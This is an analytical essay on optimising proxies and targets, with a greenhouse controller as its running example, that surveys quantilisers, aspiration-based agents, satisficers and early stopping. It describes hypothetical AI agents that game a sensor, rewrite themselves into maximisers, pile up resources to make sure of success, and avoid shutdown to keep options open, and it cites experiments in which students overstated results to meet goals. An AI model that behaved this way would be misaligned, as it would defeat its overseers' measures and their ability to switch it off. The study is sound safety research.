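If the variance of V is larger than that of the error, the fraction is positive and V grows without limit, but the correlation between U and V among the options above the threshold shrinks to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign because the top options are still very good, even though the proxy becomes less and less useful for choosing among them.

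The condition on the variances matters because without it the fraction can be negative. Suppose the heater under the thermometer runs hardest on the nights when the rest of the greenhouse is coldest, so that error and V move in opposite directions. With a = 1, b = 4 and k = −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, so each extra unit on the reading lowers V by a quarter of a unit. A maximiser then lowers V without limit, even though every tail is light, while a target of U = 2 lowers it by half a unit.

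In the second case, the error is heavy-tailed and its average grows as the goal V shrinks. V follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and the error for a given V is roughly exponential. As the threshold rises, the expected goal falls to 0, its lowest possible value, which Majka and El-Mhamdi call the strong form of the law. This is worse than in Theorem 5, where the expected goal only returns to its average. In their example, a thinner tail makes the fall faster, the opposite of what the independent case would suggest.

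They do not consider targets, but the effect of one can be calculated from the simplest version of their model. At a reading of 5, the average V is about 1.6, well above the overall mean of 1. At a reading of 20, it is about 0.1. A moderate target therefore works here too, provided whoever sets it knows that 5 is moderate. Both cases use specially chosen distributions, so they show only that dependence can have these effects.

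### Readings outside the familiar range

So far, the same rule has connected U to V at every reading. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two kinds of extremal failure, one in which the rule changes and one in which it was never quite what people thought.

Error can arise because the designer's model was too simple. Suppose growth at temperature T is T − T²/50, and the grower has measured it only at 8 and 16 °C. A straight line through those two points predicts growth of 13.0 at 20 °C, where the true value is 12, and 33.8 at 60 °C, where it is −12. Ignoring the curve causes a small error near the measurements and a large one far from them. *Embedded Agency* compares this to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation.

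Measurement error can also arise when the relationship between the metric and the goal changes at some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. In a simple model of this, the goal equals the metric plus one constant up to a break point and the metric plus another constant beyond it. A target below the break avoids the problem completely if the agent can hold it exactly, but a target above the break gives no protection.

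A target also needs a safety margin if the quantity being controlled fluctuates. If plants die above 35 °C and the temperature varies around a target of 33 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C, it will be too hot about a sixth of the time. The designer also may not know where the threshold is. *Embedded Agency* considers extremal failure harder to anticipate than regressional failure because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up.

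### Why more optimisation can reverse progress

Karwowski and colleagues studied a more complex case than choosing from a list, in which agents make a sequence of decisions with finitely many states and actions. They found a geometric reason why the true reward can rise and then fall. They treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies fill a solid shape with flat faces. They represent each reward function as the direction in which its total rises fastest.

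Suppose the greenhouse controller can run the main heating for up to one hour and the heater under the thermometer for up to two. An hour of main heating adds 2 points to the proxy and 3 to the crop's health. An hour of the heater under the thermometer adds 1 point to the proxy but lowers the crop's health by 1, because it scorches the nearest plants.

| Policy | Main heating | Local heater | Proxy | Crop |
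|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 h | 0 h | 0 | 0 |
| Main heating reaches its limit | 1 h | 0.5 h | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Highest proxy | 1 h | 2 h | 4 | 1 |
| Another way to score 2.5 | 0.25 h | 2 h | 2.5 | −1.25 |

A maximiser that follows the steepest path increases the main heating twice as fast as it increases the local heating, and the crop benefits. The main heating reaches its limit at one hour. After that, the maximiser can raise the proxy only by increasing the local heating, which harms the crop.

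In general, if the angle between the two reward directions is less than 90° and the agent starts away from the faces, the true reward is certain to rise at first. Each time the path meets a new face, it has to turn, and the new direction may lower the true reward. Further along the path, each step also yields less proxy reward for the same change in behaviour, which makes a turn that lowers the true reward more likely. The true reward fell after rising 19.3% of the time, based on 30,400 data points. The falls were milder for agents trained to be short-sighted.

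This picture leads to a rule for when to stop. The designer needs an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. As Karwowski and colleagues prove, a step may reduce the true reward, for at least one true reward within that angle, exactly when

proxy gained / distance moved < sin(θ) × steepest possible gain

The agent stops before the first such step. If the gain per unit of distance keeps falling along the path, as it does on the steepest path, the stopping point also has the highest worst-case true reward on the path.

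In the greenhouse example, the angle is 45° and the steepest possible gain is 2.24 per unit, so the limit is 1.58. The first stretch gains 2.24 per unit, but the second gains 1, which is below the limit, so the rule stops the controller when the main heating reaches its maximum, with the crop at 2.5.

The rule prevented the fall in every experiment. It also reduced the reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the type and size of the world, because it stops as soon as any permitted true reward might fall. If the local heater had helped the crop by 1 point per hour, the crop would have gone from 3.5 to 5 without the rule. If θ is too small, the guarantee fails, and in the worst case the result is as bad as with no rule. The rule also needs estimates of how often the policy takes each action, which are resource-intensive and noisy in large problems.

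Early stopping and a target both give up some of the proxy on purpose, but early stopping relies on the path the agent took to its score. A deviation minimiser with a target of 2.5 could just as well choose the last policy in the table, which scores 2.5 and leaves the crop worse off than the maximiser does.

### What the designer has to know

A good target depends first on the error at that particular reading. For jointly normal V and X with means of zero, a designer who wants an average V of v should set

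t = v · (a + b + 2k)/(a + k)

provided the fraction is positive. With equal variances and independent errors, t is twice v. A bias in the instrument has to be added on top.

The shape of the error distribution's tail matters more as t rises, because the worst errors dominate the high readings. Suppose the sensor has normal errors on half the nights and Cauchy errors on the other half, and the records don't show which nights had which. A reading of 5 is about 25 times more likely to come from a night with Cauchy errors than from one with normal errors, and it implies an average V of only about 0.5. The best target is close to 3, where V averages about 1. That target is not much higher than the best one for a sensor whose errors are always Cauchy.

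The designer can learn much of this in advance by taking schedules with readings close to the intended target, inspecting the plants and estimating V directly. With normal error, 50 such inspections give the average V at that reading to within about 0.1. The designer can't do the same for a maximum over a million schedules after trying only a few hundred, because no reading that high has occurred yet. When the error is unknown, the best argument for a moderate target seems to be that the designer can check the part of the range that the agent will use.

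The check is valid only if the agent reaches the target in the same way as the schedules the designer inspected, and not by warming only the thermometer.

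## What a finite target leaves open: extra certainty and the choice of means

An agent that has apparently hit its target may still be unsure that it has. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that an AI told to make as many paperclips as it can would use up ever more of the world's resources, and that asking for one million paperclips and no more may not prevent this. He reasons that a reasonable agent never assigns a probability of exactly zero to having failed, so counting the paperclips again has a higher expected value than stopping. The agent might then keep building equipment to make sure, which Bostrom calls "malignant infrastructure profusion". He allows exceptions for an AI with a special kind of motivation and for a goal that also penalises very wide-ranging effects on the world.

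### What another count is worth

Suppose the agent scores 1 if exactly a million paperclips exist at the end and 0 otherwise, and it is 99.99% sure that it has made the right number. A recount doesn't change the heap, so it helps only if the agent will correct the mistakes it finds. If a recount catches nine mistakes out of ten, the expected score becomes

0.9999 + 0.9 × 0.0001 = 0.99999

The first recount gains 0.00009, the second a tenth of that, and the third a hundredth. All possible recounts together gain less than 0.0001, but each gains more than zero, so an agent that loses nothing by recounting never stops.

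A penalty for each recount makes the agent stop quickly. With a penalty of 0.00001, it recounts once. With a penalty a thousand times smaller, it recounts four times. However, the penalty discourages only the actions it applies to. If there is a 1% chance that somebody will take a few paperclips away, locking everyone out of the building gains the agent almost 0.01, and a penalty for recounts doesn't reduce that gain. The agent also gains nothing by sparing resources that the formula leaves out, such as other people's computers.

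A tolerance band removes nearly all of the agent's reason to recount its paperclips. Suppose any number from 999,000 to 1,001,000 counts as a success, and the agent's count has a normal error with a standard deviation of 200. If the count comes out at a million, the probability that the true number lies outside the band is less than one in a million, although the agent almost certainly doesn't have exactly a million paperclips. The band doesn't rule out gross failures, such as a broken camera, a false memory or the theft of the whole heap.

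Under a squared penalty, large deviations matter most. A 1 in 10,000 chance of being one paperclip short adds 0.0001 to the expected penalty, while the same chance of having lost a crate of 1,000 adds 100.

A designer can also put the limit on the expected score instead of on the score. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI safety, gives an example in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). A satisficer, which accepts any option that reaches a threshold, has a threshold of nine expected paperclips. Once it is 90% sure of having made ten, it is content, and it neither makes more nor keeps counting the ones it has. One of the comments under the post points out a drawback by comparing two formulas:

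- min(E[U], 9), with the limit on the expected number
- E[min(U, 9)], with the limit on the number itself

The agent with the first formula would be satisfied with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is ten. The agent with the second formula would refuse that gamble, but it gains whenever it becomes more confident that it has nine paperclips, so it has Bostrom's problem again.

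Bostrom's argument fits an agent that plans with explicit probabilities better than one that learns from trial and error. An agent would need tens of thousands of attempts to learn from experience that a policy fails once in 100,000 times rather than once in 10,000. The argument also assumes that the agent's goal depends on the real number of paperclips. The greenhouse controller is scored on a reading it can see, so there is no uncertainty about tonight's score. The rest of the winter may still be uncertain, and a second backup generator, then a third, would each make a steady 20 °C slightly more likely.

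### When uncertainty calls for a weaker action

Uncertainty can also make a deviation minimiser do less. The economist William Brainard showed this for government policy in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (1967). Suppose the greenhouse is 10 degrees too cold. The controller chooses a heater setting a, and the temperature rises by b·a degrees, where b is the heater's unknown strength. Let b be 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, which gives it a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

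If the controller ignores the uncertainty, it chooses a setting of 10. The rise is then 5 or 15 degrees, and the squared deviation is 25 either way. With a setting of 8, the rise is 4 or 12 degrees, and the squared deviation is 36 or 4, which averages 20. The weaker action produces an average rise 2 degrees below the target but still scores better.

For any b with a mean of 1 and a variance of σ², the expected penalty is the square of the average miss plus the variance of the outcome:

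E[(b·a − t)²] = (a − t)² + σ²a²

Setting the derivative, 2(a − t) + 2σ²a, to zero gives

a = t/(1 + σ²) = 10/1.25 = 8

Raising the setting towards 10 brings the average closer to the target but also spreads the outcomes more widely. At 10 the average is exactly right, so a small reduction barely worsens the average but narrows the spread. An agent that maximises the expected rise in temperature ignores the spread. The expected rise equals the setting, a, so the agent turns the heater up to its limit. If the limit is 100, the temperature rises by 50 or 150 degrees.

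Central bankers know the rule well. Jerome Powell, as chair of the US Federal Reserve, compared it to starting with a smaller dose of a medicine whose strength is unknown (quoted by the Banque de France). Alan Blinder's version, in *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), is to work out the right response while ignoring uncertainty "and then do less". He called the rule extremely wise but admitted that it isn't robust.

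Barlevy (2010) explains part of the reason in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy*. The rule holds for uncertainty about the effect of the action. If the weather also changes the temperature by an unknown amount unrelated to the heater, it adds the same variance at every setting, and the best setting is still 8. Later economists found cases in which uncertainty calls for stronger action than certainty would. This happens in the greenhouse example if the heater works best on nights when the weather cools the greenhouse most. With a covariance of −3 between the heater's strength and the effect of the weather, the best setting is 10.4, because strong heating cancels some of the variation.

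The controller's caution also depends on the shape of the penalty. With plain distance instead of squared distance, the best setting is more cautious, at about 6.7 rather than 8. If the controller is scored only on whether it lands in a tolerance band of 9 to 11 degrees, it no longer has a reason to be cautious. A setting of 6.7 lands in the band half the time, but so does a setting of 20, which otherwise heats the house by 30 degrees. A setting of 8 never lands in the band. A designer who adds a band to stop endless checking may therefore remove the penalty that kept the agent from risking a large overshoot.

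An agent that guards against the worst case instead of averaging over probabilities would choose 10 in this example, because any other setting risks a miss of more than 5 degrees. Barlevy reviews such agents and finds that worst-case reasoning makes policy weaker in some models and stronger in others.

How do Brainard's effect and Bostrom's compare? Both come from the same penalty, and the controller can reduce that penalty by acting less or by finding out more. Suppose it can test the heater before the cold night:

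| Standard deviation of b | Best setting | Lowest expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 9.4 | 5.9 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 |

The controller would give up as many as 14 points for a test that halves the standard deviation, and after the test it would act almost as strongly as if it knew b. A maximiser of the expected rise would give up nothing, because it runs the heater at full power anyway. Brainard's caution therefore dominates when the agent must act now and a larger action spreads the outcomes, but the search for certainty dominates when the agent can still get information or protection at little sacrifice. More capable agents can presumably do that more often, which makes Brainard's rule a poor safeguard for them. The rule also limits only the action that moves the target variable, so nothing stops the controller from using excessive resources on its tests.

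### Why a satisficer may become a maximiser

A target usually leaves the agent with many acceptable plans. Armstrong's post argues that, for a satisficer able to modify itself, one of these is to turn into a maximiser. The argument rests on an inequality:

E[U if some agent maximises U] ≥ E[U if that agent satisfices U]

Unlike a satisficer, a maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected U. So if a satisficer has a plan that would reach its threshold, it would also reach the threshold if it turned itself into a maximiser. This is easier when the plan is complicated and the self-modification is simple. Armstrong excludes cases in which others punish the agent for being a maximiser.

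The inequality shows that the conversion is acceptable to the satisficer, but not that the satisficer prefers it. If its ordinary plan already reaches the threshold, both options are equally good, and its choice depends on a tie-breaking rule that the definition leaves out.

In a comment on his own argument, Armstrong gives a case in which the satisficer isn't indifferent. Sally, a satisficer who wants at least nine expected paperclips, is on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, she is offered nine, and if she refuses, she gets ten. She would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is too few. A maximiser would refuse the nine and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so Sally can reach her threshold only by rewriting herself as a maximiser. A satisficer that chose a whole strategy in advance would not need to rewrite itself, but only because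 it would already have planned to refuse the nine.

The incentive depends on the threshold having no upper limit. Another comment describes an agent that wants the expected number of paperclips to be between 8 and 11. It would refuse to become a paperclip maximiser, because a maximiser would make far too many. Armstrong later described a design of this kind, the doubly bounded satisficer, in *Not all non maximisers become maximisers*. It keeps its expected utility between two bounds and does not turn into a maximiser, at least not directly, but Armstrong concedes that the design isn't directly useful for anything.

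A deviation minimiser has the same protection, since a machine that maximises U would overshoot t. But it can still hand its task to a machine that maximises the probability of hitting t exactly, and such a machine might do everything Bostrom worried about. An upper bound limits the measured quantity, but not how hard the agent or its helpers work to hit the target.

### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor proposed limiting the search itself, using an agent called a quantiliser. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where she worked, introduces the idea with the example of an AI whose goal is to make money on the stock market and doesn't include avoiding a crash. A quantiliser starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the things a competent person might do. It ranks these actions by their proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction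 q, such as the best 10%.

The guarantee follows from simple arithmetic. Write D(a) for the probability of an action under the trusted distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantiliser. Cutting away the lower 90% of the distribution makes each remaining action ten times as likely, so in general Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. Let c(a) be the harm an action does, which is never negative and which the designer need not be able to measure. Then

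expected harm = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)·c(a)

The expected harm from a quantiliser is therefore at most 1/q times that from the trusted distribution. Suppose one in 10,000 of the heating schedules that growers use ruins the crop, and those schedules also produce the best readings. A maximiser always picks one of them, while a quantiliser with q = 10% does so at most once in 1,000 times.

The bound does not depend on how the proxy ranks the actions, so the factor is still ten whether the grower ranks schedules by how high the reading is or by how close it is to 20 °C. The bound also applies to handing the task over to a maximiser. If growers almost never build such a machine, the quantiliser will build one at most ten times as often as they do, whereas a satisficer has no comparable limit.

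All of this depends on the trusted distribution. *When to use quantilization* justifies the assumption by arguing that teachers may forget to include some failures in a reward, but should not forget mistakes they often make themselves. A tenfold increase in risk may be acceptable if the original risk is small but unacceptable if it is moderate. If a grower ruins the crop one night in ten, the bound allows the quantiliser to ruin it every night.

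The bound can also become much weaker over a series of decisions. Suppose a disaster requires a particular action on each of three days, and each action has a probability of 1% under the trusted distribution. The disaster then has a one-in-a-million chance of happening. A quantiliser that chooses separately each day with q = 10% can make each action ten times as likely, and the disaster a thousand times as likely. Choosing all three actions as a single plan would limit the increase to a factor of ten, but the designer would then need a trusted distribution over whole plans.

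How to train a quantiliser is an open problem, according to one reply in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation. A simple substitute is to draw ten actions from the trusted distribution and take the one with the best score. No action can then be more than ten times as likely as it would be in a single draw, because it has only ten chances of being drawn. This method needs a source of trusted actions, but no special training.

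### Agents with aspirations

A quantiliser relies on ordinary behaviour being safe. Another approach is to give the agent a target and explicit criteria for choosing among the ways of reaching it. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* introduces the simplest version, in which the agent makes the expected value of some variable equal to a given number. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) extend this to several variables and to ranges of acceptable values. They call the acceptable range of expected totals an aspiration set. For example, a shopper might aspire to buy ten apples or oranges in total, in any mixture, for no more than one euro each.

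The agent has to turn a requirement for the whole task into a requirement for each step. It first calculates, for every situation and every action, the lowest and highest totals it could still expect. The procedure is easiest to follow with one variable. Suppose an agent wants to make between 9 and 11 boxes of paperclips on average, and it has two machines:

| First action | Expected totals still possible | Aspiration after this action |
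|---|---|---|
| Use the old machine | 4 to 8 | 6 to 8 |
| Use the new machine | 12 to 20 | 12 to 14 |

Neither machine can give the agent 9 to 11 boxes on average, so for each machine the agent shifts its aspiration by the smallest distance that brings it within what that machine can deliver. The aspiration moves down by three boxes for the old machine and up by three for the new one. The agent then chooses between the machines at random, with probabilities that bring the average back into the original range. Here, each probability must be one half.

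Next it passes the aspiration from the action to the situation that follows. Suppose the old machine makes 5 boxes and leaves enough wire for at most 2 more, or makes 3 boxes and leaves enough for at most 6 more, with equal probability. The centre of the aspiration, 7, lies three quarters of the way from 4 to 8. The agent therefore aims three quarters of the way up the range that remains in either case, which is 1.5 more boxes after a good start and 4.5 after a poor one. The expected total is still right:

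½ × (5 + 1.5) + ½ × (3 + 4.5) = 7

The agent then puts a range of the original width around each new centre. After the poor start, the range is 3.5 to 5.5 more boxes, which the remaining wire allows. After the good start, the range would be 0.5 to 2.5, which goes beyond what the remaining wire allows, so the agent shrinks it to between 1 and 2. It chooses each later action by the same method until the task ends.

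With several variables, the ranges become shapes with several dimensions, which would be hard to calculate exactly. Dima and colleagues approximate them with the simplest shape with the same number of dimensions, such as a triangle for two variables or a tetrahedron for three, taking its corners from a few reference policies. They prove that the agent's expected totals end up in the aspiration set if that set overlaps the approximation at the start. The proof covers tasks of finite length in which the agent never returns to an earlier situation and knows the probability of every outcome.

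The guarantee concerns averages. In the paperclip example, the agent makes 10 boxes on average by aiming for about 7 half the time and about 13 the other half, so it may never make 10. An agent that minimised the expected squared deviation from 10 would assign this strategy a penalty of at least 9. Sally's choice depends on the same difference. She takes the nine paperclips when they are offered if she wants the number to be as close to nine as possible, but she has to hold out for ten if she wants the expected number before the toss to be nine.

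Satisficing is a special case in which the aspiration's upper limit is the highest total the agent could expect. But the ranges shift and shrink along the way, so an agent that starts as a satisficer may soon have an upper limit below the maximum. The agent then avoids maximising in some situations where an ordinary satisficer would not.

### What fills the remaining freedom

At each step the agent first picks a candidate action by any method its designer likes, then gives that action as much probability as the aspiration permits and uses the other candidates to balance it. Narrower aspirations for the later steps leave more room in choosing these probabilities. If the agent in the example halves the width of its aspirations after the first step, so that they are 7–8 boxes for the old machine and 12–13 for the new one, it can use the old machine up to 60% of the time.

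Dima and colleagues suggest several criteria for picking the candidate:

- *Low variance.* The agent prefers actions that keep the actual total close to its expected value. This would discourage it from mixing 7 boxes with 13.
- *Low disordering potential.* The agent avoids situations from which it could make the future very unpredictable, whether through a fault or on purpose. The measure is the largest entropy, or unpredictability, that any policy could produce from there.
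- *Closeness to a default policy.* The agent prefers to act as people usually do in the same task, with KL divergence as the measure of the difference.

Disordering potential is easy to calculate in small cases. If an agent can choose between n endings and chance plays no part, the potential is the natural logarithm of n. A situation with two possible endings has a potential of about 0.7, and one with a hundred has about 4.6. An agent that keeps its potential low gives up options that it does not need.

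They advise against minimising any of these criteria outright, since each is another proxy that hard optimisation might exploit. They propose combining the criteria into a penalty and making actions with lower penalties more likely, but never choosing by the penalty alone. They think some randomness may be useful in itself, because a random action is very unlikely to be harmful in some special way. That seems reasonable if harmful actions are rare among the acceptable ones. It fails in a case like the cold greenhouse, where only local heating can bring the reading to 20 °C, so every acceptable action is harmful.

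The paper proves that the agent meets its aspirations but does not test whether the safety criteria prevent harm. Several of these criteria also require the agent to know how likely each outcome is, which is hard outside small models.

### Keeping options open

The safety criteria matter because agents without them may tend to acquire options. Turner (2022) proves in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that in a range of environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps the agent's options open and avoids being switched off. He and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result to many agents that do not maximise. It covers any "retargetable" way of making decisions, meaning roughly that changing the agent's goal can redirect its choice from one set of outcomes to another.

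A small example shows how the counting works. Suppose an agent can let its operators switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose between three others. Give the four outcomes four different scores, in each of the 24 possible orders:

| Agent | Staying on more likely | Equally likely | Shutdown more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 18 | 0 | 6 |
| Deviation minimiser (one score closest to t) | 18 | 0 | 6 |
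| Satisficer that picks at random from the two best | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Quantiliser, q = 50%, all outcomes equally trusted | 12 | 12 | 0 |

For all of these agents, staying on is only a means to an outcome. It leads to more of the outcomes, so the ones that meet the agent's objective are more likely to be among them. If it led to 99 outcomes instead of three, the maximiser and the deviation minimiser would stay on in 99% of the orders. Turner likewise finds that the tendency becomes more common as more power is at stake.

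The table also shows that the result holds only if the agent's choice switches when the scores are switched. A quantiliser's trusted distribution can prevent that. If 90% of the trusted behaviour consists of accepting shutdown, a quantiliser with q = 50% accepts it at least 80% of the time, whatever the scores are. A fixed safety criterion can have a similar effect. Disordering potential, for example, is 0 for shutdown and 1.1 for staying on, regardless of the agent's target. So if both choices can satisfy an aspiration, an agent that gives this criterion enough weight will usually accept shutdown. The criterion cannot help if the aspiration requires the agent to stay on.

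"Most" refers to a count of all the ways to distribute the scores, and designers do not choose goals at random from these, so for a particular target it's better to look at the task. A controller that has to hold the greenhouse at 20 °C until April loses a great deal if the grower switches it off in January, whereas one that only has to reach 20 °C once loses nothing if the grower then switches it off and nobody scores it afterwards.

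### The price in performance

Google DeepMind objected in 2025 that limiting an agent's optimisation costs performance. The normal-error model from the greenhouse schedules, in which an ordinary schedule has an average V of 0, gives an idea of the price. Let a quantiliser choose from the schedules that growers use:

| Fraction q | Average V | Most that expected harm can multiply |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 10 times |
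| 1% | 1.9 | 100 times |
| 0.1% | 2.4 | 1,000 times |

The quantiliser with q = 10% gives up nearly two thirds of the 3.4 that a maximiser gets from a list of a million schedules. The early-stopping rule that Karwowski and colleagues tested also gave up some reward.

One reply is that the first part of the optimisation is the most valuable. Going from ordinary schedules to the top 10% gains 1.2, while going from the top 1% to the top 0.1% gains only 0.5 and raises the limit on harm tenfold. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the last part may gain nothing. If the designer wants a particular level, such as 20 °C, a higher reading has no extra value. An agent with aspirations can also use performance as one of its criteria for choosing between acceptable plans.

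The reply works less well for tasks where only exceptional results have value, such as proving a hard theorem or finding a new drug. A quantiliser can make any event, including a success, at most 1/q times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution. If one trusted attempt in a million solves the problem, a quantiliser with q = 10% solves it at most once in 100,000 attempts. To do better, the designer has to lower q, which loosens the limit on harm by the same factor, or find a trusted distribution in which good solutions are more common.

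## Pass marks and smooth penalties: evidence from people given targets

The shape of a penalty decides how much an agent gains by gaming its measure at each distance from the target. Suppose a worker reports their own output and is d units short. Claiming one unit that doesn't exist then gains the following number of points:

| Units short, d | Bonus of 100 for reaching the target | Piece rate of 1 per unit | Squared penalty |
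|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 19 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The last column shows how much one false unit reduces the squared deviation, d² − (d − 1)² = 2d − 1. A single false unit helps a worker earn the bonus only if they are one unit short, but under the squared penalty it is worth more the further the worker is from the target, as with the greenhouse thermometer.

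Workers can also claim several false units at once, and how many they claim depends on how much they mind lying. Suppose each false unit carries a burden of 7 points, from a bad conscience and the risk of discovery. With the bonus, anyone up to 14 units short will claim enough to reach the target. With the squared penalty, a worker who is 10 units short will claim six false units and stop, because the seventh would gain only 7 points, which is no more than its burden. With the piece rate, nobody lies. But if lying carries no burden, the piece rate gives the worst result, because a piece-rate worker has no reason to stop, while a worker with the bonus or the squared penalty claims just enough to reach the target.

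### A goal of nine words

*Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, 2004) tested whether goals lead people to lie about their results. In each of seven rounds, 154 students had one minute to make words from seven letters. The experimenters told 57 of them to do their best and gave the others a goal of nine words a round, which only about one in ten people had reached in a pilot study. Of the students with a goal, 53 could earn $2 for each round in which they reached it. The other 44 received a flat $10, as did the students told to do their best.

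Afterwards the students checked their own words with a dictionary and ticked a box for each round to show whether they had made nine or more. Those with a reward also paid themselves from an envelope of dollar bills. Everyone put their workbook and answer sheet into separate sealed boxes, so nobody seemed able to compare the two. But an extra round had used different letters for each student, which let the experimenters match each workbook to its answer sheet.

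| | Do your best | Goal, no reward | Goal, $2 a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated at least once | 10.5% | 22.7% | 30.2% |
| Claimed nine after making eight | 4 of 27 | 10 of 29 | 16 of 33 |

False claims were most common just below the goal, as predicted in the bonus column of the first table. Some students in the goal groups lied about some rounds and admitted failure in others. They averaged 7.5 valid words in the rounds they lied about and 5.0 in the rounds they reported honestly.

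Some of the false claims were presumably mistakes, since a student with eight valid words and one invalid word might honestly count nine. To check for this, Schweitzer and colleagues looked at how often students who had made nine words ticked the box for fewer. Among students told simply to do their best, errors in the two directions were about equally common, but in both goal groups overstatement was clearly more common. The students were also selective about how they cheated. Only one took an extra dollar for a round in which they had admitted missing the goal, although nothing stopped the others from doing so.

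The evidence that goals increased lying is stronger for the goal with a reward than for the goal alone. The difference between the goal-alone and do-your-best groups was significant at the 5% level only because the tests were one-sided, meaning that they could detect only an increase. The two goal groups did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show whether money made the lying worse. It also had no group of reward maximisers, who would gain from every extra unit. The do-your-best students earned the same whatever they reported.

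### A target against a piece rate

*Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?* (Cadsby, Song and Tapon, 2010) supplied the missing comparison by paying 158 Canadian students in one of three ways for the same kind of word game: 40 cents a word, $3.60 for each round with at least nine words, or $3.60 for each round in which a student ranked in about the top 15% of the session. Nine words also earned $3.60 at the piece rate. Another student marked each workbook before its owner reported a score, so the experimenters could tell when the owner had overruled a correct marker.

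| | Piece rate | Target | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct words in seven rounds | 41.6 | 43.8 | 42.4 |
| False words claimed per person | 1.5 | 4.3 | 1.6 |
| Students who claimed any | 33% | 54% | 32% |
| Students who overruled a correct marker | 25% | 46% | 26% |

The students made about as many real words under each scheme, but those with a target claimed nearly three times as many false ones. The lies again clustered near the target. In Cadsby and colleagues' statistical model, a student's odds of lying fell by about three quarters with each additional word they were short of nine.

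The result is less certain than the table suggests. A quarter of the deliberate false words in the target group had no effect on pay, for example when somebody with seven words reported twelve instead of nine. Excluding those words and the rounds in which a lie could not raise pay, the target group claimed 0.50 false words a round against 0.18 for the piece rate, a difference that just misses significance at the 5% level. Each scheme had only one session, so anything unusual about that session could have affected the result. Honest students also earned much less with a target than with the piece rate. If they reached nine words in 15% of rounds, as in the pretest, they made about $3.80 in all, against an average of about $16.60 with the piece rate. Some students with a target may have lied because they felt the scheme was unfair, a possibility Cadsby and colleagues mention.

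The experimenters also show that theory alone cannot predict which scheme will produce more lies. In their model, people weigh the money against guilt, and guilt can grow with the size of the lie in different ways. Consider two students who have each made eight words:

- One feels guilt worth $1 for every false word. With the target, a single false word gains $3.60, so this student lies. At the piece rate it gains 40 cents, so the student is honest.
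- The other feels guilt worth $4 for lying at all, and no more for a bigger lie. With the target, this student is honest. At the piece rate, eleven false words gain $4.40, and every further word is pure profit.

One student in the piece-rate group behaved rather like an agent that maximises a reward, claiming 38 false words, almost half of the group's total of 79. A piece rate may therefore tempt fewer people to cheat but set no limit on how much they cheat. Cadsby and colleagues suggest auditing unusually large claims under a piece rate and a random sample of successful claims under a target.

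### The target and the cliff

Target pay combines a number to aim for with a cliff, a sudden jump in pay at that number. Students given a goal but no reward had the number without the cliff, and they may have lied more than students without a goal. Students in the tournament faced a cliff but couldn't know how many words they would need to get past it. They lied about as often as students paid a piece rate.

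This suggests that people lie to clear a sharp cutoff mainly when they can see where it is. But students may also have been more reluctant to lie in the tournament because a lie there took a bonus from another student, while a lie about the target only used up research money. The goal without a reward is not a clean test either, because the answer sheet had only two boxes, so a student who wanted the satisfaction of success still faced a sharp cutoff between them.

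Neither experiment penalised people smoothly for their distance from a target, so the prediction that a squared penalty moves gaming away from the target rests on arithmetic, not on these data. The targets were also one-sided, as most targets for people are. Nobody lost anything by making twelve words, and salespeople are rarely penalised for selling too much. Someone with such a target resembles a satisficer more than a deviation minimiser. A tolerance band would add a second cutoff at its upper edge, and an agent just above the band would gain by under-reporting.

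Later work has mostly asked which goals cause harm and why. In *Reconceptualizing goal setting's dark side*, Welsh, Bush and colleagues (2019) report laboratory and field studies in which harder outcome goals made unethical behaviour worse. Learning goals, which ask people to acquire a skill instead of reaching a result, reduced it without lowering performance. *Motivated to disengage* argues that the wish for a reward does not fully explain why people with high goals cheat. Researchers disagree about whether employers should worry. In *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild*, a reply to two prominent defenders of goal setting, Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009) compare goals to a potent medicine that needs careful prescription.

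### Eight minutes for an ambulance

English ambulance services had to meet two pass marks at once: eight minutes to reach a category A call (one that might be immediately life-threatening), and 75% of these calls reached within that time. From 2002 the government included this target in its public star ratings, which gave each NHS organisation (or trust) zero to three stars. A chief executive whose trust got no stars could lose their job.

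Bevan and Hood (2006) report in *What's Measured Is What Matters* that the health inspectorate found "corrected" response times in about a third of trusts. The number of calls normally falls gradually as response times get longer. In some trusts' records, it spiked at eight minutes and then dropped sharply, which strongly implies that somebody had changed times of between eight and nine minutes.

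*Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) explains how the inspectors tested for the jump. The inspectors fitted a trend to the number of calls with recorded response times between 7:01 and 8:00 minutes, used it to predict the number in the following minute, and compared the prediction with the number recorded. The shape of the distribution matters because a spike at eight minutes can have an innocent cause. One trust had a spike at every minute, apparently because its staff often rounded times by hand.

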